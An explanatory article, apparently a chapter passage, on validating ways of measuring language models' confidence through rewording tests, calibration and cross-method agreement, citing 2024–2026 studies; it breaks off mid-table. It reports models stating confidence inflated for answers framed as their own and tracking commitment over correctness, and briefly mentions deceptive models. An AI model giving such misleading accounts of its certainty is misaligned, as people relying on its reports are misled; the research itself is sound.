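# Validating belief elicitation methods: rewording tests, calibration against known answers, and agreement between methods

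## What a credence-elicitation method measures, and why it is hard to check

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone who thinks it will probably rain tomorrow might have a credence of 0.8 that it will. Psychologists and economists have measured people's credences for decades by asking them for a number or offering them bets. Since about 2022, computer scientists have tried to do the same with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A credence-elicitation method is any procedure that takes a subject and a proposition and returns a number meant to be the subject's credence.

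A hospital could use estimates of a model's credences to decide which of its answers a doctor should check. Anyone who wants to call a model's output a lie also needs such estimates, to show that the model believed something else. But nobody can observe a credence, so nobody can check an estimate against it directly. Researchers rely on proxies instead, usually testing whether estimates stay about the same when the question is reworded, whether they match known answers, and whether independent methods agree.

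### Getting a number out of a model

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. Software draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating these steps produces the answers users see. Credence-elicitation methods differ mainly in where in this process they take their measurements. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate several of the methods with the proposition that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*, and the same example can illustrate the others.

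The simplest method, verbalized confidence, is to ask the model how confident it is. If a researcher prompts it with "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and the output is "75%", the researcher records a credence of 0.75. This method needs no access to the model's internals, so it is the only option for many commercial systems. However, the stated confidences tend to cluster. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which most were multiples of five between 80% and 100%.

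The token-probability method doesn't sample tokens. The researcher prompts the model with "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and reads the probability it assigns to "True" as its next token. In a common variant, P(True), the model judges an answer it has just given. A cruder method averages the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, point out that this average depends on how the claim is worded, so two phrasings of the same fact get different scores.

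For sampling consistency, the researcher asks "Who directed Fight Club?" many times and counts how often each answer appears. If 95 of 100 answers name Fincher, the inferred credence in Fincher is 0.95. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, it is 0.40. The researcher must first group free-form answers by meaning, since "David Fincher" and "It was Fincher" are the same answer.

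A probe uses the model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer holds while the model processes a sentence. The probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that takes such a list and returns a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit it on sentences with known labels, such as true or false, and then apply it to the activations for the *Fight Club* sentence. This requires labelled data and access to the model's weights, but probes gave the most reliable estimates when Mahaut and colleagues compared five groups of methods on eight open models.

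Economists use bets to elicit credences. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) offered models bets that gain r points if an event occurs and lose one point if it does not. A risk-neutral bettor accepts whenever its credence exceeds 1/(r + 1), so accepting at r = 2 implies a credence above one third. Varying r narrows the range of possible credences.

Another method is to have a judge, which may be a second model, turn the hedge in a model's ordinary answer, such as "It was probably Fincher", into a number. The instructions to the judge matter. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), the judge must give the probability, from 0 to 100, that the statement is true from the speaker's point of view. In *MetaFaith* (2025), the judge must rate how assertive the statement is, from 0.0 to 1.0. These scores are not interchangeable,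 because a flat "Fincher did not direct it" is highly assertive but implies a credence in Fincher near zero. Human readers take a hedge to convey a range of confidence. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had native speakers of seven languages mark the lowest and highest confidence that a hedged answer might convey. The average gap ranged from 0.22 in Italian to 0.29 in Hindi.

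### Four targets

All these numbers go by the name of confidence, and they are estimates of at least four different things.

The credence held is the model's actual degree of belief, if it has one, and the credence expressed is the degree of belief its output conveys. The two can differ in a model whose training rewarded sounding modest or confident, just as they do in a tactful person.

Another target is the probability that the model's own answer is correct, which is easy to confuse with its credence in the proposition. If a model answers "No" to "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and is 90% confident, its credence in the proposition is 0.1, not 0.9. Mahaut and colleagues separate two related quantities from earlier work by Saurav Kadavath and co-workers. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to a given statement being true, and P(I know), which doesn't require a statement, is how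 likely the model is to answer a given question correctly.

The last quantity is the objective probability of the event. For a fair coin about to be tossed, it is 0.5, whatever anyone believes. For the claim that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, it is 1, because the matter is settled. A model can have a credence of 0.6 in that claim and express it faithfully, but still be far from the objective probability.

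Philosophers disagree about how closely credence and probability are tied, even in people. Suppose you know that your evidence points strongly one way, but you don't know which way. A credence of about 0.5 seems reasonable, even though you are sure that the probability your evidence supports is nowhere near 0.5. This is the Inscrutable Evidence Argument against treating credences as thoughts about evidential probability. Lennertz defends the view against it in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* Either way, "what is the probability?" and "how sure are you?" may not be two wordings of the same question.

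| Method | What the researcher reads | Target it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | A number or label in the output | Credence expressed |
| Token probability for a given statement | Probability of "True" | Credence held, if some rule links tokens to beliefs |
| P(True) on the model's own answer | Probability of "True" | Probability that the answer is correct |
| Sampling consistency | Share of answers with one meaning | Probability that the answer is correct |
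| Probe | Output of the classifier | Whatever the training labels recorded |
| Bets and other choices | The odds at which the model accepts | Credence held, as it shows in action |
| Judge's reading | Perceived strength of the hedges | Credence expressed |

Papers that use "a confidence probe" can be measuring different things. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to predict whether the model's first answer was correct. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained theirs to predict whether repeated answers would disagree. Some methods do not examine the model's own state at all. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, list auxiliary models among the common approaches. These are separate models trained to predict whether the first model's answer is right. Their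 scores may be very useful to a hospital, but they are outside opinions on the answer and do not measure the first model's belief.

None of the quantities in the table is the objective probability of an event. Someone who asks a model for the chance of rain wants that probability and uses the stated number as an estimate of it, but the method can estimate it only through what the model has learned. Sampling can also lead people to mistake the frequency of an answer for a credence. *Hearsay or Fact?* distinguishes the probability that an event holds from the relative frequency with which an answer occurs. When a model is repeatedly asked to name a country, the share of answers that name France is not a credence in any claim, and may instead follow how often France appears in written text.

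In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions, state their confidence, and later choose whether to commit to each answer or withdraw it. Stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Token probabilities showed no such gap. Someone who treats stated confidence as the chance that an answer is correct is therefore partly measuring the model's readiness to stand by it.

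An elicitation method also needs to specify what holds the credence it measures. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times from the same starting point, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case was due to which stretch of reasoning preceded them. So "the model's credence" could mean one that the weights fix or one that the model reaches in a single conversation, and the two differ enough to matter.

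### The sceptical argument

Keeling and Street argue that scientists mean it literally when they attribute credences to language models, and that models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. Their third claim, the one that bears on validation, is that even if models have credences, the techniques for measuring them may fail to track them, in which case most published attributions are false. They argue for this claim by taking each technique in turn.

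One objection to verbal reports is that software draws the reported number from a probability distribution. A reported "75%" could therefore have been a different number, and whether it matches the credence is partly luck.

A single report of a model's confidence can be noisy, but repeating the question reduces the noise. Keeling and Street accept that if most of 100 reports fall between 93% and 97%, it is plausible to infer a credence of about 0.95. They also raise a harder problem, which averaging would not solve. Models learn to imitate human text, which includes statements about how sure people are, so a model could output "95%" for reasons unrelated to any credence of its own.

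Repetition also brings in settings that the user controls. The first is temperature. Before drawing a token, the software turns the model's raw score x for each token into a probability by dividing by a temperature T, exponentiating, and rescaling so that the results sum to one:

probability of token k = exp(x_k / T) / (sum of exp(x_i / T) over all tokens i)

A low temperature T exaggerates the differences between token probabilities, and a high T flattens them. If a model gives "True" a probability of 0.75 and "False" 0.25 at T = 1, it gives "True" 0.90 at T = 0.5 and 0.63 at T = 2. Changing T does not change the model's weights, so presumably it does not change its credence either. But the share of "True" among repeated answers would rise from 63% to 90% as T fell from 2 to 0.5.

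The second setting is the sampling rule. Under "top-p" sampling, the software draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities together pass a threshold p; under "top-k", it draws only from the k most likely tokens. The model in the earlier example names Fincher 40% of the time, Coppola 35% and Tarantino 25%. If each name is one token and p is 0.3, Fincher alone passes the threshold, so every answer is "Fincher" and an uncertain model looks certain.

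Keeling and Street think that a researcher can avoid both distortions by using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and p = 1, which leaves the distribution whole. This may not work for chatbots, because after learning to predict text they are trained further on human ratings of their answers. That training reshapes the same distribution, so it is not obvious which settings count as undistorted. Whatever the settings, Keeling and Street hold that nobody has described a mechanism that would make the spread of answers reflect the credence.

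Token probabilities avoid the lottery, but they attach to tokens, whereas credences attach to propositions. To get from one to the other takes a rule, which Keeling and Street call a bridge principle. They try three. Suppose that after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" a model gives these probabilities to its next token (the figures are invented):

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.55 |
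| "yes", "sure", "absolutely" | 0.15 |
| "No" and its equivalents | 0.10 |
| "probably", "perhaps", "unsure" | 0.12 |
| "triangle" and other irrelevant tokens | 0.08 |

The simple principle equates the credence with the probability of "Yes", here 0.55. It fails because "sure" affirms the proposition just as well, and nothing justifies leaving it out. The additive principle sums the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens, which gives 0.70. But the same sum for the negative tokens is 0.10, and credences in a proposition and its negation should add up to 1, not 0.80. The normalised principle fixes this by dividing the affirmative sum by the total of both sums, which gives 0.70/0.80, or about 0.88. It leaves out "triangle" on the grounds that the word expresses no attitude to the proposition, but it also leaves out "probably", which does express one.

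A more complicated principle might try to include "probably", but it would have to combine the probability of the token with the strength of the attitude that the token names, and there is no evident way to do that. Even if it could, a principle tied to one wording of a question would be arbitrary, because "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" mean the same thing but yield different token probabilities.

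The objection to the normalised principle is weakest where experimenters use the principle most, in prompts that force a choice between two letters. Hedging words may get almost no probability there, in which case ignoring them matters little. The dependence on wording is more serious, because no choice of format removes it. The argument as a whole shows only that the methods lack a guarantee, and whether they actually fail is partly an empirical question.

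Smolin and Wilder offer the most developed empirical reply. They treat belief as a hidden number z between 0 and 1 that is imperfectly reflected in everything a model outputs about a case. For each of 500 cases in each of three domains (screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments), they collected 16 outputs: stated probabilities, ratings, decisions and bets. They inferred z from some of the outputs and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, and allowing a second hidden number did not improve them. For the best models, one stated probability had more than 90% of z's predictive power. Weak models did much worse on every measure.

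So in strong models the outputs reflect something fairly coherent, rather than an unrelated number for each prompt. But the statistical model fixes the scale of z by assuming that the stated probability equals z on average. If stated probabilities were consistently higher or lower than the belief, z would absorb the difference and the study could not detect it. And because all 16 outputs are things the model expresses, z might be a consistent public position rather than a credence the model holds. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

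### Looking for belief inside the model

If outputs leave this open, one can ask what would make an internal state count as a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look at internal states because they doubt the usual behavioural tools. Paying people for accurate forecasts gives them a reason to report honestly, but a model cannot collect the money and may not be motivated by it. Researchers do have complete access to a model's activations and weights, which nobody has for a human brain. Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for counting a pattern in the activations, decoded by a probe, as a belief. Each requirement is a matter of degree.

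Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. We attribute beliefs to a system partly to explain its success, and false beliefs would not explain much. Coherence requires the beliefs to roughly obey logic and the probability axioms, cover compound sentences as well as simple ones, and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased. Uniformity requires the same decoding to work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Use requires the model to draw on the pattern when it produces its output, which researchers can test by altering the pattern and checking whether performance drops.

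None of the four is enough alone, including accuracy. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that separated true from false statements very well, but their data contained sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" and none like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they had given the probes some training on other negations. The probes had therefore found something other than truth. Negations are easy to add once somebody thinks of them, but it is harder to rule out properties such as "true and easy to verify online", because they coincide with truth on any list of settled facts, and experimenters can score only settled facts.

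Coherence can be tested without an answer key. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but credences in "even" and "odd" should sum to 1. However, properties other than truth can also be coherent. "Most Westerners believe it" behaves much like a truth value, so a probe trained for coherence can detect that instead. Uniformity has the same problem, since a model could track popular opinion uniformly across every subject. There is also some evidence that real models lack uniformity. In one experiment, the direction in the activations that separated true from false differed between positive and negative statements about cities.

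The last requirement, use, is the closest to what belief ordinarily means and the hardest to test. A model's behavior depends on its goals as well as its beliefs. True beliefs are as useful to a deceptive model as to an honest one, but the two produce quite different outputs. Without an account of how the model turns beliefs into text, we cannot be sure what correct use would look like.

### Reliability, validity and some notation

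Psychologists have long faced this problem with intelligence and personality, which also cannot be measured directly. They call such a quantity a construct and ask two separate questions about any test of it.

Reliability is the share of variation in scores that is not measurement noise. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes several forms, two of which matter here. Test–retest reliability is agreement between scores from the same test on different occasions, and parallel-forms reliability is agreement between scores from different wordings or formats. (The Brier score, a common measure of forecast quality, also has a component called "reliability", which is called calibration error here.) Validity is whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure. The classical approach, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies to models,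 is to look for two signs of validity. Measures of the same construct should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different constructs should not agree merely because they look alike (discriminant validity).

Low reliability limits how much validity a test can be shown to have. If a test has a reliability of 0.40, its correlation with even a perfectly measured outcome cannot exceed the square root of 0.40, about 0.63. But high reliability is only weak evidence of validity. A method could look up how famous a film is and return that as the credence in any claim about it. It would give the same score on every occasion and for every wording. Its scores might even match known answers tolerably well, since models are more accurate about famous films, but they would contain no information about belief.

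Ghosh and colleagues found something like this when they compared their probes with a classifier that used only the words of the question. At the layer where each probe first became informative, the word classifier did at least as well as the probe in 9 of 11 tests on factual recall. The probes' early success may come from the subject of the question rather than from anything the model has computed about its own knowledge.

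It helps to have symbols for the different ways in which a score can go wrong. Let b be the subject's credence in a proposition and r the score that a method returns. Then

r = g(b) + m + e

The reporting function g describes how the subject turns a credence into a report. If a model has a credence of 0.6 in Fincher and systematically reports such credences as 85%, then g(0.6) = 0.85. The term m is method variance, the effect of the way of asking regardless of the credence, such as a pull towards "True" because the prompt lists it first. The term e is noise, which differs from one repetition to the next and averages out. The equation is a simplification, since scores must lie between 0 and 1 and the terms are not fully independent near the ends of that range. Smolin and Wilder use a more careful statistical version. For stated probabilities, it assumes that g(b) = b on average and that m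 is absent, and a sceptic would question both assumptions.

Kumaran gives a reason to question the second. Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for and examined the remainder in four models on two sets of questions. In all eight combinations, the remainder still predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer. It was close to useless for predicting whether the answer was correct. If token probabilities are a good stand-in for the model's evidence about the answer, which is debatable, then part of what looks like confidence is an m that persists from one question to the next. Repeating the question would not expose this m, because it would recur each time and count towards reliability.

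A rewording test holds b fixed and measures how far r moves when the words change. A calibration test measures how often propositions with a given r are true, without observing b. An agreement test measures whether the r of one method rises and falls with the r of another. A common b would produce this agreement, but so would a common m, which is a real possibility when several methods read the same token distribution.

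## Testing whether scores survive rewording

If a model has a credence of 0.8 that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, it should have the same credence that *Fight Club* is a David Fincher film. If a method returns 0.8 for one sentence and 0.5 for the other, at least one score is wrong, and a researcher can see this without knowing the model's credence or who directed the film. A rewording test makes this comparison for many propositions, each worded in several ways.

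### Building the test

Almost any part of a prompt can vary:

| What changes | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition | "Paris is a city in France" | "Paris is a French city" |
| Instruction | "Answer the question" | "Provide an answer to the question" |
| Confidence question | "How certain are you that it is correct?" | "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" |
| Response scale | A number from 0 to 100 | Five labels from "certain" to "no idea" |
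| Order | "True or False?" | "False or True?" |
| Language | English | Polish |
| Who gave the answer | The model | The user |
| Framing | Success rates | The matching failure rates |

The versions have to mean the same thing, or the test will penalise a method for responding correctly to a difference in meaning. Mahaut and colleagues had a language model write ten paraphrases of each sentence in their data. They then used a second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, to keep only the paraphrases that both followed from the original and implied it, about eight per sentence. Some of the examples they print are still loose. One original sentence says that Michie Mee is an actress by profession, and a paraphrase says "Michie Mee is an artist who acts for a living". A model could reasonably have different credences in those two.

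Xia and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide which answers meant the same thing, and had two people review a sample of 200 of its judgments. One reviewer approved 97.5% of them and the other approved 96.5%.

The result of a rewording test depends on which paraphrases the researchers choose. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models to grade language learners' writing, Kishore (2026) warns that near-identical paraphrases hide error, while paraphrases that alter the grading criteria inflate it. Kishore advises researchers to fix the content first, vary only features that should not matter, and have two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent.

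When a model answers a question and then rates its own answer, rewording the prompt can change the answer as well as the score. If one prompt leads to "Fincher" with a confidence of 0.8 and another leads to "Coppola" with 0.3, the two scores concern different propositions, so the gap between them is no evidence against the method. To avoid this, Xia and colleagues vary only the instruction and always take the model's most likely next token, which removes randomness from sampling. They compare scores only across prompts whose answers match the answer to a default prompt. On their four sets of questions, between 64% and 88% of prompts passed this filter.

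The filter makes the comparison fair, but it probably makes the methods look more stable than they are. It removes prompts that change the model's answer, and prompts presumably do this most often when the model is unsure. The remaining scores would then come disproportionately from questions on which the model is confident, where scores are less likely to change. Consistent with this, the share of prompts that remained was highest on the two sets of questions that were easiest for the models.

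### Measuring the movement

The simplest statistic is the standard deviation of one item's scores across wordings. Xia and colleagues average it over all items and subtract the result from 1 to get a score for prompt robustness:

P-RB = 1 − (average over items of the standard deviation across wordings)

If a method's scores for each item never differ by more than a small amount ε, their standard deviation is at most ε/2, a maximum reached when half the scores lie at each end of the range. The method's P-RB is therefore at least 1 − ε/2. A high P-RB does not guarantee that the scores for every item are stable, because it is an average, and a few items with very unstable scores may barely lower it.

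P-RB values look too high if read as marks out of 1. The lowest possible value is 0.5, because scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. A method that returned a random number between 0 and 1 every time would get about 0.71. In one example, Xia and colleagues asked a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to name the electrode where oxidation occurs, and it correctly answered "the anode" under all ten instructions. P(True) was 1.00 under five of them and 0.00 under the other five, which gives the minimum P-RB of 0.5. Verbalized confidence was 0.95 every time.

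Whether a given amount of movement matters depends on how much the items themselves differ. A wobble of 0.02 is harmless if scores range from 0.1 to 0.9 and serious if they all lie between 0.90 and 0.96. Psychologists deal with this by splitting the variance of the scores (the square of their standard deviation) into parts. In the simplest version, one part comes from differences between items and the other from differences between wordings:

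reliability = item variance / (item variance + wording variance)

With an item variance of 0.04 and a wording variance of 0.01, the reliability of a single wording is 0.04/0.05 = 0.80. If the researcher averages the scores from k wordings, the item variance stays the same and the wording variance shrinks to a kth of its size. The Spearman–Brown formula expresses this in terms of the reliability R of one wording:

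reliability of the average of k wordings = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

For four wordings this gives 3.2/3.4, or 0.94. The formula assumes that the wordings' effects are independent, as if each wording were drawn separately from the set of acceptable wordings.

P-RB and reliability can rank two methods in opposite orders. Method A below is the one just described, and method B gives nearly every item the same score (both are invented):

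| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between items | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Standard deviation between wordings | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| P-RB | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Reliability of one wording | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Nearly a third of the variation in Method B's scores is due to wording, even though the method looks almost perfectly robust. A method that returned 0.7 for every proposition would have a P-RB of exactly 1.

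A change in wording can lower every score by the same amount, or it can change which items score highest. A uniform shift doesn't matter if the scores are only used to rank answers from most to least doubtful, but it counts as error if they are used as credences, because 0.7 and 0.6 are different credences. Kishore gives a separate coefficient for each use.

Random noise is a third source of variance, and researchers often mistake low noise for reliability. Kishore illustrates this with simulated grades for 120 short texts. The simulation had three models, each using four versions of the grading instructions and running each version five times. Repeated runs of the same model and instructions agreed closely, with a coefficient of 0.93, but the reliability of one run was only 0.74 when the choice of instructions and the choice of model both counted as error. A researcher who wants one particular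 model's credence would not count the choice of model as error, and Kishore's figures then imply a reliability of about 0.84. More repetition hardly helps, because it only averages out the noise. Using five runs of one version raised reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while using one run of each of the four versions raised it to 0.84.

Kishore chose those variances for teaching, but real variances can be worse. *Measured or Real?* (2026) estimated how difficult each question in a science test was for each of 15 models, using 32 prompt configurations that varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. With one configuration, no model's estimates had a reliability above 0.65. With all 32, reliability was at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.85 with 32 configurations implies a reliability of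 only 0.15 with one. The study measured correct answers, not confidence, but most confidence experiments use a single prompt.

Averaging works only if it is done over whatever causes the scores to vary. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examined a probe-based score for comparing models and found that its reliability was 0.018 with one wrapper (the text placed around each test item). Averaging over unlimited items would have raised the reliability only to 0.021, but unlimited wrappers would have raised it to 0.541.

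### Stable averages and unstable facts

In 2024, Mahaut and colleagues gave an early demonstration that an overall measure can hide much of the effect of rewording, using models that are weak by current standards. They made ten versions of their test sets, each with one randomly chosen paraphrase per item. They then measured how well each method ranked true statements above false ones, or questions the model could answer above those it could not. Ranking quality varied by only 5 to 10 percentage points across the versions for any method.

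They then looked at single facts, using only the trained probe. Its score barely changed between paraphrases for many facts, but for many others it varied a great deal, with standard deviations of up to 0.5. For a fact with many paraphrases, a standard deviation of 0.5 means that about half of the scores were near 0 and half near 1. A very small number of facts reached 0.7. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is possible only with very few scores and a formula that divides by n − 1 (the pair 0 and 1 gives 0.71), so the equivalence check had presumably removed most of those facts' paraphrases.

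The two findings are compatible because rewording makes the scores for some facts less accurate and others more accurate, which leaves the ranking as a whole about as good as before. This is little help to a doctor who has to decide whether to check one particular answer, because the wording can still distort that answer's score.

The same study also translated its statements into French and Polish. Probes trained only on English still ranked true statements above false ones, with ranking scores of 0.73 to 0.91 in French and 0.61 to 0.91 in Polish, where a random ranking would get about 0.5. How closely the probes' scores for individual facts agreed across languages depended heavily on the model. In models with at least 40 billion parameters, English scores correlated at 0.87 or more with French ones and 0.77 or more with Polish ones. In the 7-billion-parameter models, the correlation with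 Polish fell as low as 0.35. The low figures may partly reflect the models' poor Polish, since a model that misinterprets a sentence would not be expected to give it the same credence as the English original.

### Does the method move, or the belief?

Mahaut and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge of some facts is itself unstable and depends too much on how a claim is worded. In the equation r = g(b) + m + e, they attribute the change in r to b, the credence. But it could also come from m, the effect of how the model is asked. A probe that had learned to react to certain words would produce the same pattern even if the model's credence never changed. The test measures only r, so it can't show whether b or m changed.

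The likely cause of a change in score depends on which part of the prompt the researcher reworded. If the model has already answered and only the confidence question is reworded, the proposition and the evidence stay the same, so the credence probably does too, and the change in score more likely comes from the method. Rewording the proposition may change the credence itself, because the new words may lead the model to retrieve different information, much as people sometimes can't recall a fact until a question is phrased in a familiar way. If several unrelated methods all gave a lower score for the same paraphrase, a change in the credence would be the better explanation.

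*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) searched a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for the internal components that contribute most to inflated verbalized confidence, then repeated the search with three rewordings of the confidence question. Between six and eight of the ten highest-ranked components stayed the same, but the average size of the measured effect varied about threefold across the four prompts. The rewordings seem to involve mostly the same components to different degrees, which fits a change in how the model reports its confidence better than a change in what it believes. This is weak evidence because it comes from one small model and one set of questions.

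If the credence itself changes with rewording, the method has correctly detected the change. But a quantity that swings from 0 to 1 between paraphrases fails Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence requirement, so it is a poor candidate for the model's belief about the fact.

### High robustness and failed correlations

Xia and colleagues' results look much more reassuring than the probe scores from 2024. They tested ten methods on 11 models, and nine had an average P-RB of at least 0.93 on every set of questions. The exception was a probe that reads the model's state at the last token of the answer, which scored 0.86 to 0.92. Verbalized confidence scored 0.986.

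For verbalized confidence, however, the test was easy. The ten variants changed the instruction for answering the question, but the answer stayed the same, so the later request for a confidence level was nearly identical each time. Xia and colleagues therefore ran a second test that varied the request itself in seven ways. Some versions changed the range of the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 10, or percentages), some replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and two asked the model to choose from 13 phrases such as "Highly Unlikely". P-RB fell to 0.913, meaning that the average standard deviation rose about sixfold, from 0.014 to 0.087. Part of the increase may come from the researchers' conversion table, which counts "Almost certain" as 0.95. A model that is completely sure would appear to shift by 0.05 if it answered 1 on the numeric scale and "Almost certain" in words.

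Ghosh and colleagues set verbalized confidence a harder test in October 2026, and it failed. Their study was pre-registered, meaning that they committed to hypotheses and pass marks before collecting the results. It covered five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and six kinds of question: popular facts, obscure facts, deliberately difficult short-answer questions, school arithmetic, and easier and harder competition mathematics. With 500 questions for each combination of model and kind, there were 15,000 cases. They elicited confidence in three formats:

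- a whole number from 0 to 100;
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea";
- a choice between answering and passing, where a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2 and a pass earns nothing.

If the three formats measured one stable quantity, questions that scored high in one should score high in the others. Ghosh and colleagues required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats. The correlations were 0.13 between the number and the labels, −0.07 between the number and the choice, and 0.25 between the labels and the choice.

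These findings do not contradict Xia and colleagues', because one study reworded the confidence question and the other had the model choose between answering and passing. As with Smolin and Wilder's bets, the payoffs set a threshold. Here, answering has a higher expected score than passing when the model's credence is above two thirds. The choice therefore shows at most whether the credence is above or below two thirds, and only if the model chooses the option with the higher expected score.

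The statistics also differ. P-RB measures how far scores move, while a rank correlation measures whether items keep their order. The two can disagree when scores are bunched together, as they were here, with 13,121 of the 15,000 numbers at 90 or above. A method that returned a random number between 0.90 and 1.00 would have a P-RB of about 0.97 because its scores could move so little, but its scores under two wordings would be uncorrelated.

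The bunching also weakens the case against verbalized confidence. Stated confidence hardly varies, so its correlation with the labels is bound to be low, and a figure of 0.13 does not prove that the two measure different things. It does show that stated confidence carries little information about which questions the model finds doubtful. Stronger evidence against verbalized confidence is that the model still chose to pass 26.8% of the time when it had stated 90 or more, even though a model that was 90% sure would expect to gain 0.7 points by answering.

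Ghosh and colleagues tested only small models from one family. The failure may be milder in stronger models, since Xia and colleagues found that larger models gave more consistent confidence across versions of the request. They also found that changing the scale or the key word altered the order of items less than switching to verbal phrases did.

The bunching persists in more capable models. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. When Dai and Wang raised the lower end of the scale to 60, reports stayed clustered near the top instead of spreading over the new range. A report of 95 is 95% of the way up a scale from 0 to 100, but only 87.5% of the way up one from 60 to 100. A model that keeps reporting 95 thus appears to lose confidence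 because the researcher moved the endpoint. The models still often reported round numbers, even on unusual scales such as 0 to 73.

A 0–20 scale worked best, with confidence separating right answers from wrong ones better than on the 0–100 scale in all six models and in a seventh that Dai and Wang added for this comparison. But coarser scales did worse in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, where Jhang (2026) gave four models probability problems with calculable answers. Scales of 0 to 13 and 0 to 15 increased the average error by 7 to 12 percentage points compared with 0 to 100. The tasks may explain the difference, since Jhang's models had to work out a probability and then convert it into an unfamiliar unit, while Dai and Wang's only had to rate their own answers.

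### Whose answer is it?

Some changes that look irrelevant shift nearly all scores in the same direction. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) had six open models rate each of the four options in multiple-choice questions in turn. The same option appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier answer in one condition and in the user's message in the other.

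The models were more confident in answers presented as their own. Across the six models, the difference averaged 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for a stated percentage and 26.8 for verbal labels. For the stated percentage, it ranged from 1.5 to 35.4 points depending on the model. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. The open models also showed it on arithmetic problems, common misconceptions and questions without listed options, though the gaps were mostly smaller. Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, would produce the opposite pattern.

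The model's confidence rose when answers seemed to be its own, even though the experimenters had attributed all four options to it, including ones it would not have chosen. The two conditions are arguably not equivalent, because if a model usually gives answers it has grounds for, the fact that it gave an answer is some evidence that the answer is right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. But only one option can be correct, so the four confidences should sum to 100%. Depending on the method, they summed to between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, and to between 198% and 315% when they seemed to come from the model. Whatever the cause, the scores in the second condition are further from a coherent set of credences.

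The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of authorship, because the prompts also differed in wording. One asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and only one introduced the item as a question that came with an answer. These differences could explain some of the gap.

An ordinary set of paraphrases would not reveal this effect, because every version presents the answer as the model's own. Kishore built a comparable fault into the simulated grades by adding a bonus for longer texts. Neither the reliability analysis nor the usual checks of agreement with human graders detected it. It appeared only when Kishore tested directly for an effect of length.

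### Framing and multiple estimates

Framing tests change how the facts are described but keep the correct answer the same. Suppose 60% of patients are in group A, where a treatment succeeds 50% of the time, and the other 40% are in group B, where it succeeds 40% of the time. The overall chance of success is 46%. A second version gives the failure rates instead, 50% and 60%, and asks the same question. Any gap between a model's two answers is an effect of wording, and because the correct answer can be calculated, the researcher can also measure each answer's error.

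Jhang used pairs like this to study a popular remedy for unstable scores, which is to ask for several estimates in one response and average them. The same four models also solved problems in which they had to update a probability on new evidence. The figures are averages in percentage points:

| What the model has to give | Gap between framings | Error on updating problems |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 9.22 | 5.05 |
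| A short calculation and one estimate | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Several estimates | 0.16 | 7.75 |
| Several estimates with weights | 4.04 | 10.51 |

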